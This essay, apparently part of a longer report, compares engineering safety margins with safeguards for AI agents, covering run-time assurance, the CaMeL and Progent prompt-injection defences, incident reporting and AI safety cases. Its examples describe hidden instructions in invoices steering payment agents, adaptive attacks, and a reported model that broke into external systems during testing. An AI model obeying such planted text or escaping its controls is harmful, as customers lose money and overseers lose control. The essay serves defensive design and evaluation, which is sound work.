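Codes also reduce margins, usually more slowly. *ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code Evaluation and Equivalence Study* (Oland, Lower and Rose, 2017) reprints a history of the American safety factor for pressure vessels by Martin Bernstein and Lloyd Yoder. Before the Second World War, the factor was 5, so the stress in a vessel could not exceed a fifth of the steel's breaking strength. During the war, the code committee lowered the factor to 4 to save steel. In mid-1998 it allowed 3.5 for a limited group of materials, and it expected to extend this to the main tables in about 1999. For a steel that breaks at 80,000 pounds per square inch, the permitted stress rose from 16,000 to 20,000 and then to about 22,900.

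A shortage, rather than a discovery about vessels, prompted the wartime change, although decades of good service later supported it. The second change was partly commercial. Most other countries did not use this factor, so their manufacturers could offer thinner, cheaper vessels. In 1996 the committee asked an associated research council whether a reduction would be safe. The council reviewed the improvements since the early 1940s and recommended the reduction. Bernstein and Yoder mention better methods of analysis and inspection, compulsory quality control since 1973 and a long record of satisfactory service.

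A good record at a factor of 4 shows that 4 was enough, but not that 3.5 will be. The case for 3.5 therefore depends on the improvements. Vessels already in use abroad at higher stresses could have provided more direct evidence, but Bernstein and Yoder mention them only as competition.

The separate yield limit, by then two-thirds of the yield stress, also kept many of the increases small. A steel that yields at 30,000 and breaks at 75,000 gained less than 7%, compared with 14% for the steel above. New data have also sometimes led the committee to lower the permitted stresses at high temperatures significantly.

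The reduction from 4 to 3.5 gave owners of old vessels an incentive to recalculate. A vessel that needed a one-inch wall under the old factor would need only seven-eighths of an inch under the new one, so a wall that had lost a tenth of an inch to corrosion would pass again. The Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Rules Board expected many attempts to justify higher pressures or thinned walls by the new figures alone, according to its *Permitted Stress Values for Boiler and Pressure Vessel Calculations*. In March 2007 the board unanimously confirmed that owners may not use a higher stress than the code allowed when the vessel was built.

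This is sensible, because an old vessel may not have had the inspections and quality control that justified the lower factor. Likewise, if a better classifier justifies raising the email company's daily limit from £50 to £100, customers who still use the old classifier should stay at £50.

### Whether success leads to failure

Northridge fits a pattern that the engineers P. G. Sibly and A. C. Walker described in 1977. They studied the bridge disasters at the Dee (1847), the Tay (1879), Quebec (1907) and Tacoma Narrows (1940). In their account, the first designers of a new kind of bridge are cautious. When those bridges stand, later designers make them longer and lighter, until an effect that had been too small to notice makes one collapse. The Tacoma Narrows bridge had a main span of 2,800 feet and girders only eight feet deep. Its designers had allowed for the steady push of the wind, but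 a moderate gale made the deck twist until it broke.

Henry Petroski, an American engineer who wrote widely about failure, developed the idea and stressed that the disasters came about 30 years apart. He suggested that each generation of engineers forgets the doubts of the one before. The next disasters, in 1970, fitted this pattern. They included the Cleddau Bridge in Wales, where a section collapsed during construction and killed four workers. *Structural design failures* attributes the collapse mainly to the buckling of a plate above a pier, which the designers' analysis could not predict.

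The regular timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because bridges fail often and the authors chose which failures to count. If three disasters happened at random times between 1847 and 1970, the chance that all three would fall within a year and a half of even spacing is about one in 11,000. But if a suitable collapse happens every two years on average, there is a 47% chance of finding one in each of the three required periods. Petroski's own forecast, for about 2000, had a mixed result. London's Millennium Footbridge opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because pedestrians made it sway, but it did not collapse.

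Sibly and Walker also started from failures. To learn whether reducing margins is dangerous, a researcher would have to list every kind of structure whose margins shrank and count how many later failed. That list would include pressure vessels, for which Bernstein and Yoder report a good safety record. Individual disasters can also have several causes. At Quebec, the engineers lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet without properly recalculating the bridge's weight, which was as much an ordinary error as a new effect. The Comet and Ronan Point fit the pattern poorly, because neither design followed a long series of increasingly bold ones.

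So there is little reason to expect a disaster every 30 years. There is better support for the idea that a record of success becomes less relevant as designs grow. After Northridge, researchers compared 91 joint tests and found that deeper beams could bend less before they broke, which is the kind of effect Sibly and Walker had in mind. Agents are also taking on longer tasks and using more tools, so a clean record on ten-minute tasks may be weak evidence of how they will perform on week-long ones.

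### A partial ban and a pause

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that several cars had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no car crashed. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued its city service, with more than half a million rides a week.

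California responded much as the British government did to gas at Ronan Point, quickly removing the most dangerous exposure and leaving the rest in use. Waymo's low injury-crash rate was not enough to decide the question because it is an average over all its driving. The ban has the right scope only if the failure depends on freeways. City streets also have construction closures. Mistakes there are less dangerous because speeds are lower, but the regulator should still ask for evidence that the cars recognise those closures.

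Anthropic acted without waiting for a regulator. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The emergency change of 1994 likewise stopped new uses of the joint but did not address buildings that already had it, and Los Angeles did not order inspections until February 1995. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the filters' weaknesses also affect models already on sale. The reviewer should also ask what result would end the pause, because "improve" could mean a miss rate of 5% or 0.05%.

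### Incident reports that could change a margin

Both decisions were judgement calls. A standards body would need to know how often safeguards fail in use to revise margins by rule, and existing reporting duties don't provide this information.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for the first report, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A US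 federal order requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but it doesn't cover a car that enters a closed road and hits nothing.

These reporting duties will reveal the worst events, but a theft of £5,000 through a hidden instruction would probably fall below all the thresholds. The reports also won't provide a failure rate, because nobody has to report how many attacks the safeguards stopped.

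Suppose ten companies use the same classifier, whose developer claims that it misses at most one attack in 10,000. Together they face 50,000 attacks a year, so they should see no more than five successful attacks on average. If the claim were true, they would see ten or more only about 3% of the time. A standard could therefore require that ten successful attacks in a year halve every customer's payment limit until the developer explains them. If the true miss rate were four in 10,000, this rule would catch the problem 99.5% of the time. A single company facing 5,000 attacks would need a threshold of three successful attacks to keep false alarms comparably rare, and would catch the same problem only 32% of the time.

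The rule works only if the companies count failures in the same way. Each report should give the version of the model and its safeguards, the conditions of use, the kind of failure, and the number of attacks in the period. The confusion over old welding flaws in Los Angeles shows why companies have to define a failure before they start counting. Reports should also include near misses, such as a fraudulent payment that a bank happened to stop. Every fractured joint at Northridge was a near miss, because no frame fell down.

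Companies would also have to look for failures that nobody has noticed. Some steel frames had cracked in the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989, but inspectors found most of the damage only after 1994, when they knew what to look for. The email company could have people check 500 randomly chosen payments a month. If they find no fraud, the rule of three puts the share of fraudulent payments below about 0.6%. These checks would miss rare thefts but would reveal a common kind that customers had overlooked.

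### When to reopen a margin

The company and its insurer should agree in advance which events require them to reconsider the margin, because after a failure the company will have an incentive to call it a freak accident. Four kinds of event should be enough, even if nobody has lost money.

The most urgent case is a *new failure mode*. Suppose a thief persuades the agent to split one large payment into 40 small ones, a trick no tester had tried. Raising the classifier's threshold for suspicion by 20% would be a guess. The company should put the affected customers back on the payment rule the same day, then add the trick to its tests and look for similar ones.

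*Use outside the tested conditions* is easier to detect automatically if the company has recorded those conditions as numbers. If it tested invoices of up to £2,000 in English and German, software can hold back a £9,000 invoice or one in Polish for a person to approve. The margin for the tested invoices can stay the same.

An *error in the analysis* should prompt a review of the margin, whether it overstated or understated the risk, as the NRC requires for reactor calculations. If the company finds that its scoring program counted some successful attacks as failures, it should rescore every test that used the program. Until it has finished, it should apply the lowest limit that any plausible correction would give.

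The last trigger is a *changed model*, even if somebody else changes it. Steel mills altered the beams without any change to the building code, and a supplier may update a rented language model overnight. The email company should record the model's version with every payment and stop automatic payments to strangers when the version changes. It can restore the old limit after the new version passes the same tests and some new ones.

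## Putting a certified limit around a stronger heuristic

A developer can often avoid choosing between a certifiable method and a better heuristic by using the heuristic for the main task and adding a small component that provably limits the damage when the heuristic goes wrong. Control engineers have a standard design for this, the *Simplex architecture*, based on a principle its originator Lui Sha calls "using simplicity to control complexity".

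*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a program that sorts lists. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct, and a fast one that is too complicated to prove correct. They run the fast one first, but allow it only to move items, not to add, delete or change them. A simple check then tests in one pass whether the items are in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

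Sorting is an easy case because software can check the finished answer. A robot's commands have to be checked before they run, because a bad one could cause a collision. The Simplex architecture does this by checking whether a simple controller could still keep the system safe after the command.

### When to switch

The design has a high-performance controller, a simple verified controller and a switch between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. Before each command runs, the switch predicts the resulting state. If that state is recoverable, the command goes ahead, and otherwise the simple controller takes over.

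Suppose a robot cart is driving towards a wall and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. At speed v it needs v²/4 metres to stop, so a state is recoverable if

distance to the wall ≥ v²/4.

The cart is 5 metres from the wall and moving at 4 metres per second. Its neural network commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second. This would put the cart 4.59 metres from the wall, moving at 4.2 metres per second and needing 4.41 metres to stop, so the switch allows it. Repeating the command would put the cart 4.16 metres from the wall and needing 4.84 metres to stop, so the switch blocks it and brakes, stopping the cart 18 centimetres from the wall.

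This guarantee requires no proof about the network. The cart starts in a recoverable state, the switch allows only commands that lead to another recoverable state, and braking keeps the cart in one, so the cart never hits the wall provided the brakes work as assumed. If a wet floor weakened them by 5%, the cart would need 4.64 metres to stop and would crash.

Designers therefore make the switch act early, with a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how long the switch waits between checks. Working out which states are recoverable is much harder for most machines than for a cart, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that this limits how good the switching rule can be. The simple controller takes over too often if engineers underestimate the recoverable region, and too late if they overestimate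 it. The switch also needs a rule for handing control back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the learned controller resumes once the system is safe and stable.

The Boeing 777 uses a version of this design in which the backup has no formal proof. Its normal flight control software is complex and was new when the aircraft was introduced. The backup uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years by 2008. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the backup can handle.

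### Rescuing an F-16

Aviation engineers call this kind of protection *run-time assurance*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it saved a student pilot in May 2016. He passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system continually predicts the path this manoeuvre would follow and starts the manoeuvre when that path, plus a buffer, would meet the terrain on a stored map.

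The designers worried as much about unnecessary rescues as about late ones. One pilot said that a single false alarm would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers decided from the results that a rescue would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. The email company could likewise design its limit to stop only payments that customers would want stopped.

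The requirements also ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. The system does not act during landing or refuelling, and the pilot can switch it off. These exceptions are sensible, but the system gives no protection when one applies, so a reviewer should ask for a list of them.

Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change the main controller. This greatly helps an AI developer who retrains a model every month, because the limit on the model's actions still holds even if the new model's failure rate is unknown. Hobbs and colleagues rightly still want some confidence in the main controller. A cart whose network always drives at the wall would be useless even if the brakes kept it safe, and every rescue depends on the brakes working. The standards organisation ASTM has published a standard for run-time assurance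 in unmanned aircraft.

### Making an agent's actions recoverable

A developer can often make an AI agent's actions easier to undo. For example, a completed payment may be impossible to recover, but if the email company holds all payments to new recipients for a day, it can still cancel them during that time. The hold enlarges the recoverable region.

Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify for the simple part, and all three apply to the company's payment check. Faults in the complex part must not corrupt the simple part, so the agent must have no way to edit the checking code. The check must run in time, which here means before the money leaves. It must also keep working whatever the complex part does, even if the agent crashes or sends thousands of requests.

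### How CaMeL protects an agent

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) applies fixed rules to every tool call an agent makes. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) explains the ideas that CaMeL shares with similar designs. Suppose a customer writes, "Pay this month's invoice from Harris Plumbing."

1. *A planning model writes the plan.* It sees only the customer's request, and turns it into a short program that finds the invoice, reads the amount and account number, and makes the payment.

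2. *Untrusted text can't change the plan.* Ordinary software runs the program. The planning model never reads the invoice, so nothing written there can add a step such as sending the customer's contacts to a stranger.

3. *A second model reads the invoice in isolation.* It can only return values, such as an amount. The software stores them in variables, which the plan can pass to a tool without the planning model seeing what is in them.

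4. *Every value carries labels.* They record where it came from and who may read it, and a value made from several others inherits all their restrictions. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dave another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

5. *A policy checks each tool call.* The company's policy might require that account numbers come from the customer's own records. If a hidden instruction makes the second model return a thief's account number, the label shows that the number came from the invoice, and the software blocks the payment or asks the customer.

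The certificate states that no tool call breaks the policy, as long as the labels are right and nobody has tampered with the software. It does not depend on either model recognising an attack.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares the published results for CaMeL and similar designs. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, or about one-twelfth fewer. It also used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded.

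The guarantee doesn't cover every attack. CaMeL does not try to stop a document from producing a misleading summary. Its developers also showed that private information can leak through *side channels*, observable effects of a program's behaviour that the labels don't track. The policy can also fail because a label is wrong. For example, if a customer pastes a stranger's text into a request, the system treats that text as the customer's own words.

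Other requests, such as "If this email is a meeting request, add it to my calendar," don't fit the design because what happens has to depend on the untrusted text. The usual solution is to ask the customer for approval, which brings back the risk that people approve things without reading them.

### Fewer approvals

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons such as 77% against 84% leave out the main benefit of fixed rules, which is that the agent needs less human supervision. Companies rarely let an undefended agent act alone and usually make it ask a person before each consequential action. An agent with fixed rules needs to ask only when an action would break them.

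They tested this on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini and counted the approvals the agent needed for the tasks it completed. FIDES hides untrusted text in variables, as CaMeL does. Prudentia, their own design, also tells the planning model the rules.

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels and policy only | 32.4 | 35.5% |
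| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

The count leaves out failed tasks, so an agent could improve its figure by failing more often. Failure rates do not explain the first three rows, because those agents completed similar shares of the tasks overall.

Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because it can ask the customer whether to trust a document instead of asking about each action. If an email contains ten tasks, the customer can declare the email trustworthy once rather than approve ten actions. But if the customer overlooks a hidden instruction in the email, the agent can carry it out without asking again.

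Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would spot and refuse harmful actions. If a person instead has a 90% chance of catching each one, independently, an attacker who can trigger 20 requests has an 88% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.9²⁰). That chance falls to 19% if the software refuses everything after the second request. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* simulated an attacker who fully controlled the model and could keep asking. Human approval without fixed rules always failed eventually. A cap on requests helped, but only fixed rules reduced the severe actions to zero. The company should therefore use approvals for doubtful cases that its rules allow, and never let an approval override the most important rules.

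### Two tests of Progent

Progent checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. A developer can add Progent to an existing agent without rebuilding it. A language model normally writes the rules for each task and may revise them during the task. The software enforces the rules exactly, but the model that writes them is a heuristic. If it writes a bad rule, the customer may lose money even though the certificate still holds.

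Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent in June 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They were concerned that developers had tested such designs mainly against fixed attacks. Developers had tested the twelve heuristic defences in the same way before adaptive attacks broke them. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack aimed at the model that writes the rules did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time.

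This is encouraging but weak evidence. The evaluation included only one kind of adaptive attack, and its milder wording may itself have made the agent less likely to obey. Narisetty and colleagues also work for a company that builds its security tools on this approach.

Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack, from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded against that model even without Progent, yet adding it cut the completion rate from 56.3% to 28.5%. In the banking tasks, it cut attack success from 19.0% to 1.9% with no loss of useful work. A developer should therefore measure attack success and task completion for each kind of task, because an average can hide both the benefit and the lost work.

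By contrast, the adapted versions of Progent and CaMeL in *INFUSE* gave no clear protection, and Progent again greatly reduced the amount of useful work completed. With Progent, attack success against Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%.

AgentDojo gives an agent separate tools for sending a message or making a payment, so a rule can refer to the recipient. The agents in *INFUSE* instead did everything through a command line. The adapted controls had to infer what each command would do, and a task that involves installing software and editing files needs many of the same commands as an attack. The CaMeL adaptation also left out the separate interpreter and the isolated second model, so the agent still read the untrusted text. The results are a good reason to doubt that a developer can easily add such controls to a command-line agent, but they provide little evidence about the full CaMeL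 design.

### What good rules leave behind

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (November 2026) shows how much the choice of rules matters by comparing four sets of rules on 33 attack variants. A list of permitted tools would let 27 variants through, simple checks on each tool's inputs would let through 18, and more careful checks would let through 6. Rules that permit only what the particular task needs would let through 1.

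The study then ran 13 tasks with two small open models and fixed attacks. Under the strictest rules, the larger model tried to do what the attacker wanted in 84% of 156 trials, but the attack succeeded in only 7.7%. All 12 successes came from one task, in which the agent had to write a report on the pressure in an industrial plant, and the attack worked in every trial of that task. The rules allowed the agent to write the report and could not detect that its contents were false.

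The strict rules barely hurt performance here. The larger model completed 99% of its ordinary tasks with or without them, and the smaller one improved from 50% to 71% because the rules also stopped its own mistakes. Progent's performance dropped much more, probably because a small model wrote its rules, while the researchers in this study wrote theirs for 13 tasks they knew well. A company can do the same if its agent does a few predictable jobs, but not if it sells a general assistant.

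The study also simulated an attacker who controls the model completely. With heuristic guardrails alone, average harm reached 10 on a scale of 0 to 10. The strict rules held it to 0.69, with no severe actions. These figures depend on the study's scoring method, which gives every written file a 3 regardless of its contents. If operators would rely on the pressure report to decide whether to shut down the plant, a false report might deserve a 9. The average would then be about 1.15, and one task in 13 would end in a severe action. The rules limit which actions the attacker can take, but the company has to judge how harmful the permitted actions could be.

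### Less testing for the same loss

A certified limit also reduces how much testing the heuristic needs. Suppose each customer's agent receives one malicious invoice a day, a successful attack could take £20,000, and the email company wants to keep the average loss below £1 per customer per day. The classifier may then miss at most one attack in 20,000. By the rule of three, the company needs 60,000 random trials without a miss to support that rate.

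If the payment code limits transfers to new recipients to £50 a day, a classifier that misses one attack in 50 is acceptable, and 150 trials without a miss are enough to test for that rate. The limit also caps the loss if an attacker finds an input that always gets past the classifier, which no number of trials can rule out. The attacker can then take at most £50 a day from each customer until somebody notices.

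The company also needs a limit on the total across all customers. If the same input works on 10,000 agents, the thief could take £500,000 in a day without exceeding any individual limit. Neither limit helps if he controls an approved supplier's account, so the second term of the risk bound still has to include that possibility. With both limits in place, the company can improve the classifier, or switch to a model trained with a method such as SecPO, without redoing the proof for the payment code.

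### When the combination works

A certified limit is useful if somebody can write the rule down, the harmful act has to pass through a point where software can check it, and the system has a safe fallback.

Developers can sometimes create a point where an agent's actions can be checked by replacing its command line with a tool that installs software only from an approved list. The agent becomes less flexible, but a rule can now refer to the software by name. *INFUSE* hints that the set-up matters. It repeated 456 attacks that had succeeded against its own command-line agent on two commercial coding agents with more structured tools, and only 22% succeeded again. Some of that fall is to be expected, because *INFUSE* chose attacks that had already worked once, and the products differ in other ways too.

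Refusing to act is often a safe fallback, but not always. Sha mentions hospital pumps that let patients give themselves morphine by pressing a button. A pump that refuses a dose above the limit leaves the patient in pain but prevents a fatal overdose. The same refusal could kill someone who depends on a steady supply of another drug. For the email company, a late payment to a plumber does little harm, while late wages could leave a family unable to pay the rent. The company might send wages automatically to accounts it has paid before, and hold only wage payments whose account details have changed.

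The hardest condition to meet is usually that somebody can write the rule down. Software cannot check a rule like "Recommend the best supplier." Suppose a customer asks the agent which of three suppliers is the most reliable, and one of them has hidden instructions on its website. The agent recommends that supplier, and the customer signs a bad contract. The agent read only permitted pages and never tried to pay anyone. Asking the customer to approve the contract would not help, because the attacker has deceived the customer.

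Research agents have the same problem. If an agent summarises 40 studies of a drug, someone who plants text in one of them could make the summary play down a side effect. Unlike a sorted list, the summary can't be checked quickly, and a reviewer might have to read all 40 studies. Labels of origin wouldn't help much, because everything in the summary comes from untrusted documents. The developer could require a quotation for every figure and have software confirm that the quoted words appear in the study. That would catch an invented figure, but not a side effect that the summary leaves out.

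## Writing the requirements into an AI safety case

The email company's agent now has a proved limit on payments and a classifier with recorded test results. Someone outside the company, such as its insurer, has to decide whether the combination is safe enough to use. A safety case sets out the company's reasoning so that the outsider can challenge it.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The *objective* states how safe the system has to be. The *argument* breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. *Evidence* supports those claims, and the *scope* gives the conditions in which the case holds. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also calls for writers to record every known doubt (a *defeater*) and either refute it or openly accept it as a remaining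 risk.

Suppose the company's evidence is that the classifier caught all 10,000 attacks, and its claim is that hidden instructions will not harm customers. In the argument connecting the two, the company has to explain who wrote the attacks and why real thieves would write similar ones. A defeater might be that the testers wrote only in English. The company can refute it by testing other languages, or restrict the scope to English invoices.

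Published safety cases and templates sometimes leave out the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a template in which evidence directly supports the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. A reader of such a case can check the test results but not the reasoning that leads from them to the claim.

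The reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the safety case shows otherwise. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators began to set goals and left operators to show how they would meet them. Offshore oil adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

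Buhl and colleagues think this flexibility suits frontier AI because nobody knows which precautions will be enough for future models, so fixed rules could soon be out of date, and because developers know more about their models than regulators do. They concede that reviewers may judge inconsistently, that outsiders may struggle to check long technical documents, and that regulators may do favours for companies. They suggest turning the best practices into fixed rules later, for models of similar ability.

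Their sample objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in 10 million. By the rule of three, a developer would need 30 million years of operation without such an event to support this directly. Early safety cases therefore argue that a model is not capable enough to cause the harm. Buhl and colleagues expect this argument to fail as models improve. Developers will then have to argue that their safeguards work or that the model would not use its abilities harmfully. Methods for showing either are immature.

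### What companies and laws require

Google DeepMind's framework includes safety cases, according to Feakins and colleagues. Anthropic's policy used to require something similar, an "affirmative case", once a model could automate enough AI research. The company had to identify the main risks from a model with harmful goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force in December recommends a "strong argument" for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following that recommendation on its own. It does promise to hold itself to the recommendation if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

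Anthropic also promises a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out the evidence, the safeguards and a judgement on whether the benefits justify the risk. The August 2026 report has most parts of a safety case under another name. Anthropic builds its discussion of misaligned models from eight numbered claims and lists the limitations. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the report treats automated research and weapons less formally.

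The chief executive and another company officer normally decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. An outside review is compulsory only if a model can automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review at other times, but thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not request one for the August report. The August report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude may find mistakes, but its approval is weak evidence about whether such models deceive people. An outside review is feasible, since METR reviewed the pilot version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

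Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and the company's leadership decides. The framework sets an objective and a review process but requires less than a full safety case. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version in August, after an unreleased model got into external systems during hacking tests.

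Among the legal texts, the EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a safety case, because companies that sign it must justify the risks they accept. California's law requires less of large developers, who must publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for the EU and California laws and for New York's RAISE Act, which may be why these laws leave so much to the developer.

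None of these companies or laws requires developers to prefer proofs to tests. A company that obtains a proof gets no formal credit for it and has to explain in its own argument why the proof deserves more weight than a test.

### What critical-systems engineers would add

Bloomfield and Rushby have worked for decades on the safety of systems such as flight controls, and they prefer proofs in principle. They compare two arguments that a nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb. One is that the core contains too little of the necessary material. The other is that the core contains enough, but is very unlikely to melt into a shape that would explode. The first argument, which relies on the reactor's design, is much stronger. For the same reason, they rank a proof that software has no critical defects above statistical testing, provided that somebody has dealt with the doubts about the proof's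 assumptions.

A proof nevertheless covers only a small part of their process. They divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps:

1. describe the system's surroundings;
2. state what the system should do;
3. look for hazards;
4. write safety requirements;
5. check that the requirements deal with all the hazards;
6. specify how the system will work;
7. verify that it works that way;
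8. assemble the safety case.

They report that no modern aircraft has crashed because of a failure in step 7, where a proof would help. The failures arose in step 5, often because of mistakes in the first four steps. Before the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar criticism of Guaranteed Safe AI, which they think addresses only steps 1, 4 and 7.

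This record is a good reason to spend more effort on hazards than on proofs, but it doesn't show that verification is easy for AI. Aircraft engineers verified their software mostly by reviewing and testing code they understood, with very little formal proof. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so step 7 could become a major source of accidents.

Habli and colleagues are more concerned that developers write safety cases for a model in isolation. Their BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") links four arguments. For the email company, one would cover the rented language model, another the part that reads invoices, and a third the whole system, including the payment code and the people who use it. An ethical argument at the top would address who gains, who might lose and whether the balance is fair. A claim that the language model resists 98% of attacks then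 matters only through its effect on payments.

Studying the whole system can reveal hazards that no test of the model would find. In intensive care, nurses are supposed to have a written prescription before they give a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may tell them to give it immediately and write the prescription himself or herself later. Habli and colleagues warn that an AI system that required an electronic prescription could interfere with emergency care. The email company should therefore watch how its customers actually pay invoices before it decides what the agent may do.

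Feakins and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the BIG paper, argue that safety cases for frontier AI take their name from engineering but use too little of its method. They say too many of these cases conclude that a model is safe because tests before release found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the bird-strike test is only one of many checks. They add that developers can't justify safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation and nuclear power while leaving out what those industries do.

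The criticism is only partly fair to Buhl and colleagues, who say that developers should start the case during design and update it after release. For instance, if a case assumes that a model refuses a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should track the actual share. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this advice but consider it too brief. Copying the older industries would not guarantee success either. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

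### When the case becomes paperwork

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for about 30 years, and had treated the case as a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues cite the review as a warning to organisations against adopting safety cases without the attitude behind them.

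An AI company could easily do the same by starting its safety case after announcing the release date. The writers would then look for evidence that supports the release. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for encouraging this kind of reasoning, and thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks throughout development.

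They recommend a *hazard log*, a running list of what could go wrong, linked to the actions that should reduce each risk. They also want a named person to accept whatever risk remains. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend *counter-cases*, which are arguments that the system is unsafe. Buhl and colleagues would have different parts of the company write, review and stress-test the case.

The counter-case is probably the best answer to Greenblatt, because its author succeeds by finding a problem and it is harder to fake than a log. A reviewer can test whether a safety case was more than paperwork by asking what the company changed because of it. If the company changed nothing about the agent, either the design was excellent from the start or the company didn't look hard enough for problems.

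### An invented example: the payee

Suppose the email company wants its agent to read customers' mail and pay invoices of up to £2,000 without a person checking each one. The figures in this example are invented. Two obvious hazards are paying the wrong account and paying the right account the wrong amount. The company writes a claim about each hazard.

The first claim is "Received text cannot cause a payment to an unlisted payee." The company can certify this, and the entry in the safety case needs four parts:

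- *Specification.* Whatever arrives in the mail and whatever the model outputs, every payment order names an account that is on the customer's list at that moment, and no received message can change the list.
- *Assumptions.* Only the payment code holds the bank credentials. Only the customer can edit the list, after logging in on a separate screen. The servers run the same version of the code that the proof covers.
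- *Evidence that the assumptions hold in use.* Every night, a separate program compares the bank statements with the lists. The server checks a digital fingerprint of the code before running it. Hired testers try to steal the credentials and edit a list.
- *Response to a failure.* A single payment to an unlisted account stops automatic payments for all customers, because they share the same code.

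One known doubt is that an email could persuade the customer herself to add a thief to her list of payees. The certified claim would remain true, because the thief would then be a listed payee. The company therefore needs a separate claim about how customers add payees, with its own evidence.

### The amount

The second claim is "The amount is right." The company can't certify this because no formula defines the right amount. The supplier may have made a mistake, or agreed a discount by telephone. Even to test the claim, the company has to define an error. It asks two experienced bookkeepers to work out separately what the customer owes, and counts the agent's amount as wrong if it differs from the figure they agree on.

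The company draws 3,000 invoices at random from its customers' recent mail, and the agent makes no errors. By the rule of three, its error rate is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The company triples this to 0.3% in case conditions change. The tolerated rate is 0.5%, so the claim passes. Other results would have led to different decisions:

| Tests | Errors | Upper limit from the tests | After tripling | Below 0.5%? |
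|---|---|---|---|---|
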